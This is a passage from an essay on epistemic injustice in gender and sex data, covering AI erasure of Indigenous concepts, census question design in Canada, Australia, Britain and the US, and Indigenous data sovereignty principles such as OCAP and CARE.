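*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) describes four harms. A model may magnify prejudiced views in its training data, people may use it to fabricate such views, it may lack the concepts needed to interpret a group's experience, and it may give groups unequal access to information. *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* (Mollema, 2025) adds "generative hermeneutical erasure", in which language models keep explaining the world in statistically dominant,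 mostly Western terms, so that people who rely on them gradually stop using their own terms.

Mollema uses the example of the Akan people of Ghana, who explain persons partly through *okra* (what gives life to the body), *sunsum* (an activating principle), *mogya* (blood as a person's social nature) and *ntoro* (a spiritual inheritance from the father). In July 2025 Mollema asked ChatGPT what gives life to the body, what drives a person, why humans are social and how fatherhood shapes children. None of the answers mentioned the Akan concepts. Mollema grants that a model can define these words on request and need not answer in Akan terms by default, but objects that it never mentions them unprompted.

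One objection is that Akan and Western people share most of their practical knowledge, such as taking an umbrella when it looks like rain. Mollema replies that shared knowledge survives because it is common in the training data, while distinctive knowledge disappears. That is a fair answer, but the evidence for erasure has a larger gap. Four questions to one chatbot show what it omits. Erasure, as Mollema defines it, also requires that Ghanaians come to use their own concepts less, and nobody has shown that by reading a chatbot's answers. Showing it would take a study of users over several years, with a comparison group that used the software little or not at all.

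Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, try to make such claims testable. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.) They ask anyone who alleges erasure to specify six things. A clinic that uses a language model to turn intake notes into referral letters makes a convenient example:

- the target, or what the output erases, here the patient's being Two-Spirit;
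- the object of analysis, where the erasure shows, here the letter;
- the base knowledge that the output ought to reflect, here the notes;
- the background conditions, an unjust pattern that nobody should reproduce, here the suppression of Indigenous gender roles;
- an alternative output that reproduces the pattern less, here a letter that keeps the patient's word;
- the de-emphasis, or how the actual output plays the target down, here by writing "this male patient".

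Erasure then means that an object meant to reflect the base knowledge gives the target less emphasis than an alternative that does less to reproduce the background conditions. This definition helps to locate the fault. If the notes contained "Two-Spirit" and the letter does not, the model dropped it. If the receptionist never recorded the word, the erasure happened at the reception desk. If the patient has a broken wrist and would rather the hospital did not know they are Two-Spirit, a letter without the word may be the better alternative. Liu and colleagues allow comparisons with outputs that the system could never generate, so a program with only two labels can still be accused of erasure even though it cannot produce a third.

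Liu and colleagues reviewed nine earlier papers on erasure and found that few stated what a better output would be. One of the nine compared how readily a model completes "I am from" with each country's name against that country's share of the world's English speakers. Liu and colleagues ask why the model's completions should match those shares rather than, for instance, the nationalities of its users. Their definition of erasure covers outputs, though they acknowledge that erasure can also result from how people design a system or choose its data. Evidence of erasure is also not enough to show that someone has been discredited, because a letter can erase something about a patient whom everyone in the building believes.

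Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, propose a number for each kind of harm, the gap between an ideal condition and the actual one:

Δ = |I* − I|

For testimonial injustice, I* is how reliable the speaker is and I is how much credibility the hearer gives them. If a patient is right about their own gender 98% of the time and staff treat their statements as 60% reliable, the deficit is 0.38. For contributory injustice, I* stands for all the concepts that a marginalised group could add to those a society shares, and I for the ones that others take up. Quaresmini and colleagues admit that this simplifies the philosophy, and they count a deficit as an injustice only when it is systematic and follows identity-based prejudice. The main difficulty is setting I*, because someone has to decide how reliable a person is about their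 gender before measuring how far others fall short, and people who disagree about what gender is will choose different numbers.

### Is a database a listener?

Quieting and testimonial injustice both need an audience, and a database isn't one because it can neither understand people nor be prejudiced against them. But a designer decided which answers to accept, and a nurse will later read the entry and act on it. Fricker's concept of pre-emptive injustice fits the designer's decision fairly well, at least if the designer left a group out because its members' word seemed worthless. It fits less well if the designer copied the field from an international standard without thinking about it.

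Hermeneutical injustice can occur without a hearer. Milano and Prunkl (2025) argue in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* that profiling can deplete the concepts people need to interpret what is happening to them, and that it fragments what they see and know, which makes it harder for them to compare experiences. A two-value field could have a similar effect. If a clinic treats its Two-Spirit patients badly but has filed them under "male" and "female", no one, including the patients, can discover the pattern from the records.

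These replies work, but they depend on evidence from outside the database. The same two boxes do little harm in a clinic where the nurse asks each patient how they describe themselves and writes the answer in the notes. To show that a field discredits people, a critic has to look at what staff do when a patient's own description differs from the entry in the field.

Hummel (2026), in *Privilege Under Review*, applies this demand for evidence to debates about AI in health care, where he thinks writers often presume prejudice without demonstrating it. Clinicians who follow software over a patient may be showing automation bias, a tendency to trust machines over people, whoever they are. Automation bias may be bad medicine, but it is not prejudice in Fricker's sense. Hummel also endorses a condition from the philosopher Morten Fibieger Byskov, that people suffer epistemic injustice only on matters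 about which they have relevant knowledge. Passengers, for example, have a strong interest in how a pilot flies, but a pilot who doesn't consult them does not wrong them as knowers.

Patients are not in the same position as passengers when they report their own gender. Ajmani and colleagues hold that people should be able to state their gender without being questioned. Hummel's condition would support nearly the same result for identity, because nobody else is better placed to know it, but not for a hormone level. Social roles are harder to judge because some of the relevant knowledge may belong to a family or community. Among the Diné, for example, elders helped direct children towards the work of a nádleehí. A clinic that accepted any individual's statement but ignored the community's could avoid an epistemic wrong to the individual while committing one against the community.

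Dotson would reject the demand for proof of prejudice, because on her account pernicious ignorance is enough. This makes her standard easier to meet, and some will think it too easy, since almost any institution is predictably ignorant of something that matters to someone. Hummel concedes that arguments about evidence can themselves be unjust, which is a difficulty for his own position. A clinic that asks patients to prove that staff disbelieve them, and then disbelieves the proof, repeats the problem.

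### Wrong labels that silence nobody

An Indian passport might list a hijra as male, which is wrong by her own account. Her guru, her household and the families who hire her for *badhai* know she is a hijra and may never see the entry. At a border, the same entry could matter a great deal. Whether a wrong label silences someone depends on who relies on it and whether those people can hear the person's own account in some other way.

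Some people also choose a wrong label because it gets them into the right hospital ward or keeps a hostile relative from finding out. Critics who call every such entry violence against the person overlook the person's own judgement. But the choice may be a reaction to a real threat, and then it comes close to testimonial smothering.

### Does "violence" stretch the word?

Lugones wrote about rape and about people whom slaveholders worked to death. Using the word "violence" for a drop-down menu as well can seem to trivialize it. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias point out that today's data extraction lacks the brutal physical violence of historical colonialism. In a 2024 paper, Mollema responds that AI systems help police and armies locate, classify and imprison people in ways that resemble colonial policing.

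That is true of some systems, but it relies on a different example. A facial-recognition network that directs arrests has force behind it, while a shop's mailing list that addresses a non-binary customer as "Mr" does not. The anthropologist David Graeber offers a better argument for the cases in between. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (2025), a paper on machine-learning research, recounts his argument that patients who need care have to study an institution's rules and imagine what its officials want, while the officials make no comparable effort to understand them. Patients do the paperwork under threat of losing treatment. Graeber called this structural violence, and on his account the clinic's form could qualify when a patient who will not tick a box does not see a doctor.

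Ajmani and colleagues call epistemic injustice at its worst "a violent act", and link the suppression of health information to high suicide rates among trans people. The link they cite is a correlation, which other hardships could partly explain. Dotson's definition doesn't require physical harm, and replacing "violence" with "silencing" would not weaken her analysis. The word "violence" is most defensible where someone with power over a person can enforce the category.

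### When misclassification is also an epistemic harm

A record misclassifies a person when its value is wrong for what the field is supposed to hold. Drawing on these accounts, it seems reasonable to call this an epistemic harm as well when three further conditions are met:

1. The person, or their community, knows something relevant to the purpose of the record.
2. Because of the category, or the way people use it, that knowledge fails to reach those who act on the record. They may overrule it, the person may withhold it out of a reasonable fear, or the concept needed to express it may be missing or unused.
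3. The failure has an unjust source: prejudice, the exclusion of the group from making the categories, or a predictable ignorance that those responsible could have corrected.

A typing error usually doesn't meet the third condition, because it could happen to anyone and is easy to correct. The hijra's passport doesn't meet the second condition among people who never consult it. The conditions can also hold without misclassification, as they might for Miranda's sister if officials used the census to decide who may govern communal land. Before calling a case violence, a critic should also show that someone can enforce the category by refusing care, documents or safety to people who do not accept it.

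Readers will disagree about the third condition. The Canadian fishing survey's analysts had a technical reason for dropping the "Other" answers, and nothing suggests prejudice, so Fricker would find no testimonial injustice. A follower of Dotson might say that making the same exclusion in study after study produces a predictable ignorance, which becomes pernicious once a health office or a fisheries department relies on the results. The answer depends on how the figures are later used, which cannot be determined from the survey itself.

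None of these conditions refers to colonialism. A clinic in Leeds could meet all of them when treating a white non-binary patient, so meeting them does not by itself show that a category continues colonial rule.

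## Two positions in official statistics: more categories, or two sexes only

The people who decide what a gender field may hold work in statistics offices and ministries. They argue about whether a form should ask for sex, gender or both, and how many answers it should offer. Most of them are not thinking about colonial rule. One camp wants separate questions, room for people to describe themselves, and named options for identities that would otherwise be recorded as "other". The opposing camp wants a question about sex with two answers. Each camp has recently prevailed in at least one country. Canada published the first census counts of transgender and non-binary people in 2022, and in January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered US agencies to stop asking about gender identity.

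### The case for asking more

Governments use statistics to plan, so a group that isn't counted has trouble showing that it needs anything. In 2018 Statistics Canada asked about both gender and sex at birth in a large survey on safety. According to Girard and Ménard, the survey found significant differences in victimisation, discrimination and mental health between transgender or non-binary people and everyone else. A survey of the same people that recorded only their sex would not have revealed these differences.

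León-Giraldo, Salamanca and Quevedo, in *Between Statistical Invisibility and Surveillance*, use "statistical invisibility" for cases where a system has never collected or correctly classified the information needed to recognise a group. Their example is the Colombian death certificate, which has long omitted transgender identities, so officials cannot use it to study how trans people die. They reserve "erasure" for cases where someone has removed or restricted a system's ability to recognise a group. AI research commonly uses "erasure" more broadly, but the narrower meaning helps in comparing countries.

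Asking two questions also preserves the data on sex at birth, which Statistics Canada still uses to calculate fertility rates. Someone who answers "male" for sex at birth and "woman" for gender is counted as a transgender woman without having to tick "transgender", a word she may not use. *Filling gaps in gender diversity data in Canada* (Statistics Canada, 2022) reports that this method found 59,460 transgender people aged 15 and over in Canada's 2021 census, and that another 41,355 people were non-binary. Together they made up 0.33% of that age group.

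The question about gender takes priority over the one about sex, though. The National Academies panel advised the US National Institutes of Health to collect data on gender by default and not to confuse it with sex as a biological variable. Canada's government had adopted a similar rule in 2018, under which federal bodies collect data on sex at birth only when they need it. Opponents object to this preference for gender at least as much as to the added categories.

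Some advocates also want named options, which spare an office from sorting write-in answers. The National Academies panel proposed one, "Two-Spirit", for Indigenous Americans, citing federal mandates for data on Native populations and recommendations from the National Congress of American Indians. Its gender question offers "female", "male", "transgender" and "I use a different term", and adds "Two-Spirit" only for respondents who have already said they are American Indian or Alaska Native.

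There is a good statistical reason for that restriction. Imagine a survey of 10,000 people in which 200 are Native and two of the 200 are Two-Spirit. If one in a thousand of the other 9,800 ticked "Two-Spirit" by mistake or because they liked the sound of it, about ten non-Native respondents would outnumber the two. But the filter also means that a Two-Spirit person who does not report being Native on the race question never sees the option. The panel's question also allows only one answer, so anyone who is both a woman and Two-Spirit has to choose between them.

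### What Canada does with the answers

The 2021 Canadian census let people answer the gender question with "male", "female" or a term of their own. Among those who wrote in a term, 70.5% used "non-binary" and 2.2% used "Two-Spirit". If the 2.2% share held for all 41,355 non-binary people, it would come to about 900. That figure leaves out Two-Spirit people who ticked "male" or "female", as many might reasonably do, so it is not an estimate of Canada's Two-Spirit population.

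Few government databases will distinguish even those 900. The Government of Canada's *Data Reference Standard on Person(s)* requires federal departments to store and share gender using one of three codes: 1 for men, 2 for women and 3 for everyone else. Code 3 expressly includes people who report that they are Two-Spirit, a term the definition notes is specific to some Indigenous peoples, and it may also include people who are questioning their gender. Departments must therefore give Two-Spirit and non-binary people the same code. Because the standard leaves out a finer two-digit code, a department can comply with it and still have no way of telling a Two-Spirit employee from one who is questioning their gender.

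Statistics Canada then removed the third category from most local tables. Girard and Ménard confirm that, for the 2021 census, it randomly assigned people in that category to "Men+" or "Women+". They acknowledge that using sex at birth to guide the assignment would make statistical sense, since it correlates strongly with gender, but they thought it more prudent and respectful not to use it.

The office recodes responses to protect confidentiality, because leaving the third category out of a table would not be enough. If a village has 412 people, including 203 men and 206 women, anyone can subtract to find the other three. The office would also have to hide the number of men or women, then check every overlapping table for the same problem. Random recoding makes these steps unnecessary. It also reduces the danger to people who, as Girard and Ménard point out, face a higher risk of violence.

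The drawback is that the category disappears from most of the statistics someone might act on. Girard and Ménard expect most surveys to publish the three-way split only for the country as a whole. The monthly labour force survey doesn't publish it at all. According to a federal briefing note reported by the Western Standard, a Canadian news outlet, Statistics Canada considered a non-binary category for its unemployment reports but judged the group too small for reliable figures. Approved researchers can see both versions of the gender variable in secure data centres, but they may publish results using only one and may not devise their own recoding.

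National figures are the least useful kind for Indigenous people, because the roles that "Two-Spirit" stands in for belong to particular nations in particular places. However, no statistics office could safely publish a table showing four Two-Spirit people in one community, so the lack of local figures doesn't show that Statistics Canada is indifferent. Girard and Ménard expect the publication rules to loosen as attitudes change. They cite same-sex couples, on whom the agency at first published very little.

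Statistics Canada's *Content changes for the 2026 Census of Population* (2025) explains that, from the May 2026 census, respondents give their date of birth first, then gender, then sex at birth. The gender answers changed from "male" and "female" to "man" and "woman", or "boy" and "girl" for children under 15, after respondents complained that the old terms were biological. Two-Spirit people still have to write their answer in. The census also gained a question on sexual orientation. In earlier consultations, more detailed data on trans and non-binary Canadians was among the most common requests. The first results are due in early 2027, according to CP24's *What you need to know about the 2026 census collection* (2026), so nobody can yet say how much more detail they will provide.

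### Australia's "non-binary sex"

Australia's census shows how a well-meant third category for sex can fail. Before 2016, no census form let anyone report a sex other than male or female. In 2016 people could do so only by requesting a special form, and Intersex Human Rights Australia, an advocacy group, called the resulting count of 1,260 "meaningless".

In the 2021 Australian census, everyone could choose "male", "female" or "non-binary sex". The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Non-binary sex in the 2021 Census* (2022) explains that the third label referred to sex because the regulation listing the permitted census topics included sex but not gender, so the bureau did not ask about gender. It defined sex by chromosomes, hormones and reproductive organs. Respondents chose "non-binary sex" for 43,220 people (0.17% of the population), for many different reasons. The broadcaster SBS reported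 the bureau's conclusion that the option "did not yield meaningful data".

Australia also redistributed the answers, according to *Sex (SEXP)* in the Australian Bureau of Statistics' census dictionary. If someone had ticked "non-binary sex" together with "male" or "female", the bureau used the male or female answer. It randomly assigned everyone else who had ticked "non-binary sex" to male or female. Researchers quoted in Scimex's *The 2021 Census 'straight-washed' data and marginalised Aussies* called this "straight-washing". It can hardly have distorted the totals, because 4.7% of people had not answered the sex question, nearly 28 times as many as chose "non-binary sex", and the bureau filled in those answers too. The 43,220 people who chose "non-binary sex" did lose something, because they appear in no ordinary census table, though they might not have gained much from appearing in one,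 given how confused the category was.

The label also did not suit most intersex people. Carpenter (2022), the director of Intersex Human Rights Australia, notes that they typically understand themselves as female or male. The Australian Bureau of Statistics had already warned in its *Standard for Sex, Gender, Variations of Sex Characteristics and Sexual Orientation Variables* (2021) that an "intersex" answer beside "male" and "female" cannot count intersex people reliably, since many discover their variation only at puberty or later. The standard recommends a separate question about sex characteristics, but the 2026 census did not include one.

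It did ask people aged 16 and over about their gender. The options were "man", "woman", "non-binary", another term (with a box to write it in) and "prefer not to answer". A separate question asked for sex recorded at birth, and the online form showed only "male" and "female" unless the respondent clicked a link to reveal "another term".

| | Sex question | Gender question | Usual published categories |
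|---|---|---|---|
| Canada 2021 | At birth: male, female | Male, female or write-in | Men+ and Women+; three categories for larger areas |
| Canada 2026 | As in 2021, but asked after gender | Man, woman or write-in | First results due early 2027 |
| Australia 2021 | Male, female, non-binary sex | None | Male and female |
| Australia 2026 | Recorded at birth: male, female, another term | Man, woman, non-binary, another term, prefer not to answer | Sex mostly as male and female; gender data due from June 2027 |

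Some problems with the new questions are already visible. The online form told respondents to choose "another term" for sex if a birth registration said something other than male or female. But LGBTIQ+ Health Australia's *2026 Census FAQs* passed on advice from the Australian Bureau of Statistics that people uncomfortable with the question should also choose it. The answer will therefore mix people with an unusual birth record and people who would rather not say, which is similar to what went wrong in 2021. One person also usually fills in the form for a whole household, as the bureau's *Testing of questions on gender, sexual orientation and variations of sex characteristics* (2024) notes, so a teenager's recorded gender may be what a parent believes or is willing to disclose.

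Australia's census handles local terms little better than Canada's. Under the 2020 standard, the bureau's published figures count anyone who uses "a different term" as non-binary, unless the written answer is a variation on "man" or "woman". Transgender Victoria's guide *The 2026 Census* advised people to start with the word that mattered most to them, because the bureau would code only the first response. Some Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander trans women call themselves Sistergirls. One who writes "woman, Sistergirl" and one who writes "Sistergirl, woman" may be counted in different categories.

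### The case for recording sex

The best statement of the opposing position is the British sociologist Alice Sullivan's *Review of data, statistics and research on sex and gender* (2025), which the UK government commissioned. Sullivan recommends that public bodies collect data on sex by default and define "sex" as biological sex, as observed at birth. She would avoid the word "gender" in questions because respondents understand it in several ways. She accepts questions about gender identity where an organisation has a reason to ask them, but wants them kept separate from the question on sex.

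Part of the argument for recording sex at birth is that it allows comparison over time and between countries, because it does not change when laws on legal gender change or when people describe themselves differently. A researcher can compare women's wages in 1975 and 2025, or in two countries with different laws, provided everyone recorded the same thing. The Australian census has asked about sex since 1911, which is a longer run than most social statistics have.

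Sullivan's most persuasive examples are medical, and the people at risk in them include trans people. In England, the health service sends cervical screening invitations to people recorded as female. A trans man who has his record changed to "male" may still have a cervix but no longer receives the invitation. Recording him as male respects his identity but leaves out a fact about his body that a doctor needs.

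Equality law is another reason to know people's sex. Employers discriminate against women partly because women may become pregnant, and a government has to know who is female to detect this. In April 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled that "sex" in the Equality Act 2010 means biological sex, which strengthened the case for measuring biological sex.

The way trans people are recorded can change figures based on small counts, although defenders of more categories often reply that trans people are too few to affect the figures. Their reply is true of national totals. But a type of violent crime might have 980 male and 20 female offenders in a year. If the police record four trans women among the 980 as women, the male figure falls by less than half a percent, while the female figure rises by a fifth. Someone who plans women's prisons, or studies why women commit this crime, would want to know that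 the female figure includes four trans women.

Questions about identity can also produce wrong counts when people misunderstand them. The 2021 census of England and Wales asked whether people's gender was the same as their sex registered at birth. In *Gender Identity in the 2021 Census of England and Wales*, the sociologist Michael Biggs (2024) showed that people who spoke English poorly were far more likely to be counted as transgender, which suggests that many had misread the question. The Office for National Statistics later asked the regulator to withdraw the accredited status of these estimates. As with the Two-Spirit box, when a group is very small, mistaken answers from a small share of everyone else can outnumber its members.

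Finally, those who defend two sex categories point out that Europeans did not invent them. Household registers from Tang China, some of which survive at Dunhuang, listed people as male or female by age group because the state wanted taxes and labour. Any government that has to forecast births has a motive to do the same. This fairly answers the claim that a column headed "sex" must be a European import. It is much weaker evidence about gender, since a society can record who is male and female and also recognise a ritual or social role that the register omits.

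### What the US order did

Trump's order of 20 January 2025, *Defending Women From Gender Ideology Extremism and Restoring Biological Truth to the Federal Government*, goes much further than Sullivan. It defines a female as a person belonging, at conception, to the sex that produces the large reproductive cell, and a male as one belonging to the sex that produces the small one. Federal forms that ask for a person's sex must offer "male" or "female" and may not request gender identity, whereas Sullivan would often let a trans person answer questions on both. The definition is hard to apply on a form, because nobody observes an embryo's future reproductive cells, so an agency still has to rely on a birth record or on what people tell it.

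*Removal of Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity from Federal Data Collections* (Bouton and Redfield, 2026), by two researchers at the Williams Institute at the University of California, Los Angeles, compares federal questionnaires from before and after the order. By late January 2026, about 360 data collections had dropped at least one measure of sexual orientation or gender identity, and 338 of these had dropped gender identity. These collections include 36 national surveys. For 16 of the 360, the evidence was indirect, such as a category missing from published results, but Bouton and Redfield still regard the total as conservative.

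Agencies made 300 of the changes through "non-substantive change requests", a procedure meant for minor amendments, and only 34 through formal public notice. Deleting the only question that identifies a population seems to be a substantive change.

Some deletions also went beyond what Trump had ordered. Bouton and Redfield found 62 collections that removed a measure of sexual orientation, which the order did not explicitly require. A national survey of tobacco use among young people kept its question on sexual orientation but reduced a long list of answers to "straight or heterosexual" and "not heterosexual". About 15 collections dropped "intersex" as an answer, usually from a question about sex at birth. Intersex traits are physical, so this removed biological information, although the changes were justified as upholding biological truth.

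Sullivan's concern about mixing sex with identity applies to many of the deleted questions. Of the 338 gender measures, 194 were single questions, which might offer "male", "female", "transgender" and "nonbinary" in one list. A trans woman could truthfully choose "female" or "transgender", and a researcher could not determine her sex from either answer. But the other 144 measures asked separately about sex at birth and gender. Deleting the gender question from these did not improve the data on sex, which was already collected. The only effect was that the government no longer recorded gender identity, so anyone who defends those deletions has to argue that this is good in itself.

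A few measures survived because a law required them. The National Crime Victimization Survey asks whether an offender targeted someone out of prejudice against their gender identity. In March 2025 officials had interviewers skip the question. They restored it two months later, explaining that hate-crime law uses the term "gender identity" and requires them to report the statistics. Bouton and Redfield describe a similar reversal on a form for employment discrimination complaints. These two cases suggest, though only weakly, that advocates can help a category last by getting it into a statute.

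Early in 2025, agencies also took existing datasets offline, including the Census Bureau's Household Pulse Survey. A court temporarily ordered them to restore pages and data, according to the Williams Institute's *Removal of data and research from federal government websites*. The Census Bureau also retreated from plans to add questions on sexual orientation and gender identity to its population surveys, according to KFF's *Trump Administration Actions to Curb Data Collection*. In March 2026, The Census Project's *LGBTQ Data at the Census Bureau* described rollbacks across the federal statistical system and warned that they endangered public trust in it.

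In the terms of León-Giraldo and colleagues, the United States has gone from partial visibility to erasure, whereas Colombia's death certificates never made trans people visible. Erasure causes a further problem because it interrupts a data series. If a later government restores the questions, researchers will have figures from before 2025 and from after the gap, but will have to guess what happened in between. People who value comparison over time have as much reason as anyone to regret this gap.

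### Facts in dispute, and what the field is for

The two sides disagree about fewer facts than their tone suggests. Both accept that sex at birth and gender are different and that a single question mixing them produces poor data. Both have evidence that the public confuses sex with gender.

The two sides do disagree about how reliably older data recorded sex. Defenders of a sex question assume that the "sex" column recorded sex before anyone asked about gender. The Australian Bureau of Statistics thinks some people answered according to their gender identity in 2021, and its research suggests that this also happened in earlier censuses. Girard and Ménard cite Canadian evidence that earlier surveys had conflated sex and gender, and conclude that this undermines the argument from continuity. Their conclusion seems too strong, because if trans people are about 0.2% of the population, as in Canada,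 a national series would barely change even if everyone answered by gender. The effect would matter for small groups, such as the female offenders. Both countries have now added the words "at birth" to the question, which deals with most of the problem in new data.

The two positions also disagree about how well people understand questions about gender. The questions that failed in Australia in 2021 and in England and Wales were unusually confusing. Their failure is a reason to test questions before using them, as Canada did in a 2024 trial with about 222,000 households, but it doesn't show that nobody can measure gender. Australia has since tried a different design, and its results in 2027 will help show whether that design works better.

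Most of the remaining dispute concerns what the data field is for. A cervical screening programme has to identify people who have a cervix, and neither "woman" nor "female at birth" does this exactly, because some women have had theirs removed. For breast cancer, who should be screened may depend on hormones. Girard and Ménard cite a Dutch study of transgender people receiving hormone treatment as evidence that gender, too, can be linked to biology. A doctor treating a trans woman would want to know her sex at birth and her medication.

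A manager who underpays someone for being a woman is usually reacting to how she looks and sounds. A trans woman whose colleagues don't know she is trans may be underpaid for the same reason, but a dataset that records only sex at birth would count her as male. If the manager is worried about pregnancy leave, however, sex at birth may predict his behaviour better. An equality monitor who wants to track both kinds of discrimination therefore needs data on both gender and sex at birth.

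A sex or gender field can also serve as official recognition, and in that case better data will not settle the argument. Trump's order was meant to establish what the government recognises a person to be, and the statistics changed as a result. Some supporters of more categories also want recognition. They would object to the random recoding in Canada even if it caused researchers no problems, because the statistics agency would still be denying in its published table that they exist. Whether such recognition repairs a colonial harm is a separate question, and India has longer experience with it than Canada or Australia.

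### A decolonial reply to both

A critic who follows Lugones would notice that Canada let people write in any gender but published most of the results in two columns. Before publication, officials put "Two-Spirit" under "non-binary", a category in which most people mean something else. That fits Lugones's expectation that a category's most powerful members will define it. Among the write-in answers, "non-binary" outnumbered "Two-Spirit" by about 32 to one, so a policy for non-binary people will probably reflect the needs of those who are not Two-Spirit.

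The same critic might doubt that being counted is always good. In *Trans Digital Rights*, Reia, Leach and Li (2025) use the term "strategic invisibility" for the choice to stay out of official data where rights are under threat. They insist that who does the counting matters as much as being included. In the United States, for example, people who reported their gender identity to a federal agency in 2024 did so under a government that had promoted such questions. A year later, a government that refused to recognise their answers held the records. The evidence about the 360 collections does not show that officials used old answers against anyone, but respondents could not have ruled out that possibility.

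Sullivan's review is harder to criticise. Lugones's later work treated the division into male and female as a colonial imposition, but the Tang registers show that at least one state outside Europe made the same division independently. A more modest and better objection is that a sex field becomes the official account of who a person is, and excludes other knowledge, when it is the only thing a state will record about their gender or sex. As one fact among several, the field is harmless and often useful. The objection therefore applies to the US order, but hardly to Sullivan's review, which allows a second question.

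Even then, more is needed to show that the order continues colonial rule, because a white non-binary person in Ohio loses the same answer as a Two-Spirit person on a reservation. The Two-Spirit person is also denied an option that the National Academies panel had designed for Native people, since the ban on asking about gender identity keeps it off federal forms. That option may not have been a good one, because it would have counted people from hundreds of nations under one English word.

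Both camps assume that a national government should choose the categories and keep the answers. If a Diné health department wanted to know how many nádleehí its clinics turn away, it could not find out from any of these census forms, and it might not want the federal government to hold a list of those people.

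## Indigenous authority over gender data

Before a Diné health department wrote a question to count its nádleehí patients, it would have to settle who may say what the word means, who may ask, where the answers should be stored, and who may read them. Advocates of Indigenous data sovereignty, the right of Indigenous peoples to govern the collection, ownership and use of data about them, think these matters come before the number of gender categories, which is for each people to decide. A nation might want five genders in its records, or two, or no gender field at all. If officials in Ottawa or Washington drew up the list, the nation would not have made that decision, even if the list included twenty genders.

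### OCAP and CARE

Two sets of principles spell out what this authority involves. The older is OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession). The First Nations Information Governance Centre's *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®* traces it to a 1998 meeting of the committee that steered a health survey of First Nations and Inuit people in Canada. The centre argues that Western law protects a person's interest in personal information but recognises no such interest for a community. It also cites research that communities came to resent, including a 1990s diabetes study among the Havasupai of Arizona. Researchers later used the participants' blood samples to study schizophrenia and ancient migration. Gender data carries a similar risk, because an answer given to a nurse can end up in a dataset that the patient has never heard of.

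*The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) sets out principles that Indigenous researchers and their allies drafted at a workshop in Botswana in 2018. Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori Data Sovereignty Network, helped develop them, according to the University of Auckland's *CARE principles for Indigenous data*. CARE is meant to accompany FAIR, a widely used rule that scientific data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. CARE adds requirements about people and purposes because data can meet every FAIR requirement and still put people in danger, as a file naming the four Two-Spirit people in a village could.

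The last column below applies each principle to a gender field.

| Principle | Meaning | What it would require of a gender field |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership (OCAP) | A community owns its information collectively, as a person owns personal information | The nation has a say in what its gender terms mean in other people's records |
| Control (OCAP) | First Nations may seek control over every stage of research and data management | The nation decides whether to ask, in what words, and how to recode the answers |
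| Access (OCAP) | First Nations can get data about themselves, whoever holds it | A statistics office shares the original answers as well as the merged categories |
| Possession (OCAP) | First Nations physically control the data | The answers sit on a server that the nation, or a body it chooses, runs |
| Collective benefit (CARE) | Indigenous peoples gain from the data | The answers help to change something, such as a clinic that turns people away |
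| Authority to control (CARE) | Indigenous peoples set the rules, even for data that others hold | The rules bind a ministry or an AI developer that has a copy |
| Responsibility (CARE) | Data users build respectful relationships and local skills | The record keeps the term in its own language, and local staff learn to run the system |
| Ethics (CARE) | Indigenous peoples judge harms, benefits and future uses | Nobody trains a model on old answers until the community has considered it |

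Canada's census falls well short of the access principle. Statistics Canada's random recoding removes the third category from most local tables, so a First Nation cannot learn from them how many of its members wrote "Two-Spirit". The agency would reply that it promised each respondent confidentiality, and that this also bars it from disclosing answers to the respondent's own band council.

OCAP belongs to First Nations, not to Indigenous peoples in general, and it does not determine which gender categories are right. The First Nations Information Governance Centre calls it "not a doctrine or a prescription", since each community may interpret it differently. Two neighbouring nations could therefore both follow it and have gender fields that do not match. OCAP alone does not oblige a hospital to comply, but some First Nations have given the principles more force by passing privacy laws, setting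 up research review committees and signing agreements with those who want the data.

Control also conflicts with openness, another decolonial idea. In *Decolonial AI Alignment*, Varshney (2023) argues that developers who treat Western ethics as universal when they train language models repeat a colonial pattern, and suggests opening the process to excluded kinds of knowledge. He cites work that regards sharing such knowledge freely as a means of decolonisation. Under CARE, a people could decide to keep an account of a ritual gender role out of training data. The two ideas are compatible if openness means that developers should be ready to learn from communities, while communities remain free to withhold what they know.

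### Knowledge that depends on relationships

A second argument for Indigenous authority is that outsiders often cannot tell whether a category is correct. The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group's *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020) came out of two workshops and 20 months of discussion among people from Aotearoa (New Zealand), Australia, North America and the Pacific. Its guidelines describe Indigenous knowledge as often rooted in a particular territory and often relational, meaning it concerns how people, other living things and places are connected. They add that Indigenous people often focus primarily on their responsibilities to their communities.

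People who know what a nádleehí is know it partly through the work, the ceremonies and the kin involved. A programmer in Toronto who copies the word into a menu has no means of judging who it fits. Many Indigenous languages are also built around verbs and describe what people do rather than how they identify, according to Re:searching for 2SLGBTQA+ Health, a Canadian research team, whereas a gender column requires a noun. The Māori word *takatāpui* once meant an intimate companion of the same sex and now covers Māori of diverse genders and sexualities. A form with one line for gender and another for sexual orientation has no obvious place for it.

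In *Two-Spirit in Health Research*, Pruden (2022) calls "Two-Spirit" an organising tool "and not an identity", and holds that the term makes no sense outside an Indigenous community. Not everyone who uses it would agree. But if Pruden is right, a tick in a "Two-Spirit" box is better evidence of someone's connection to other Indigenous people than of a private sense of gender.

The relational view is hard to reconcile with self-identification, the rule that a person's own statement settles which gender goes on record. An Inuit family may raise a newborn boy as a girl because they recognise his grandmother in him, before he can state a gender. For some roles a sincere statement may not be enough, just as feeling like an elder does not make someone an elder. How a person experiences their own gender is a separate matter, on which that person is the best authority. If the gender a person experiences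 differs from the one their family or community recognises, a database with a single gender field can record only one of them.

Members of the working group have since made a much larger claim. *Abundant intelligences* (Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez, 2024) argues that Western rationalist theories of knowledge exclude too many ways of knowing to be an adequate foundation for thinking about intelligence. The research programme of the same name is to run for six years and lists 13 universities and research institutes and eight community-based organisations. The case for authority over gender data does not require so broad a claim. Whether someone is a godparent or a judge also depends on what other people have done and recognised, and Western registers handle both roles without a new theory of knowledge, by recording who conferred them.

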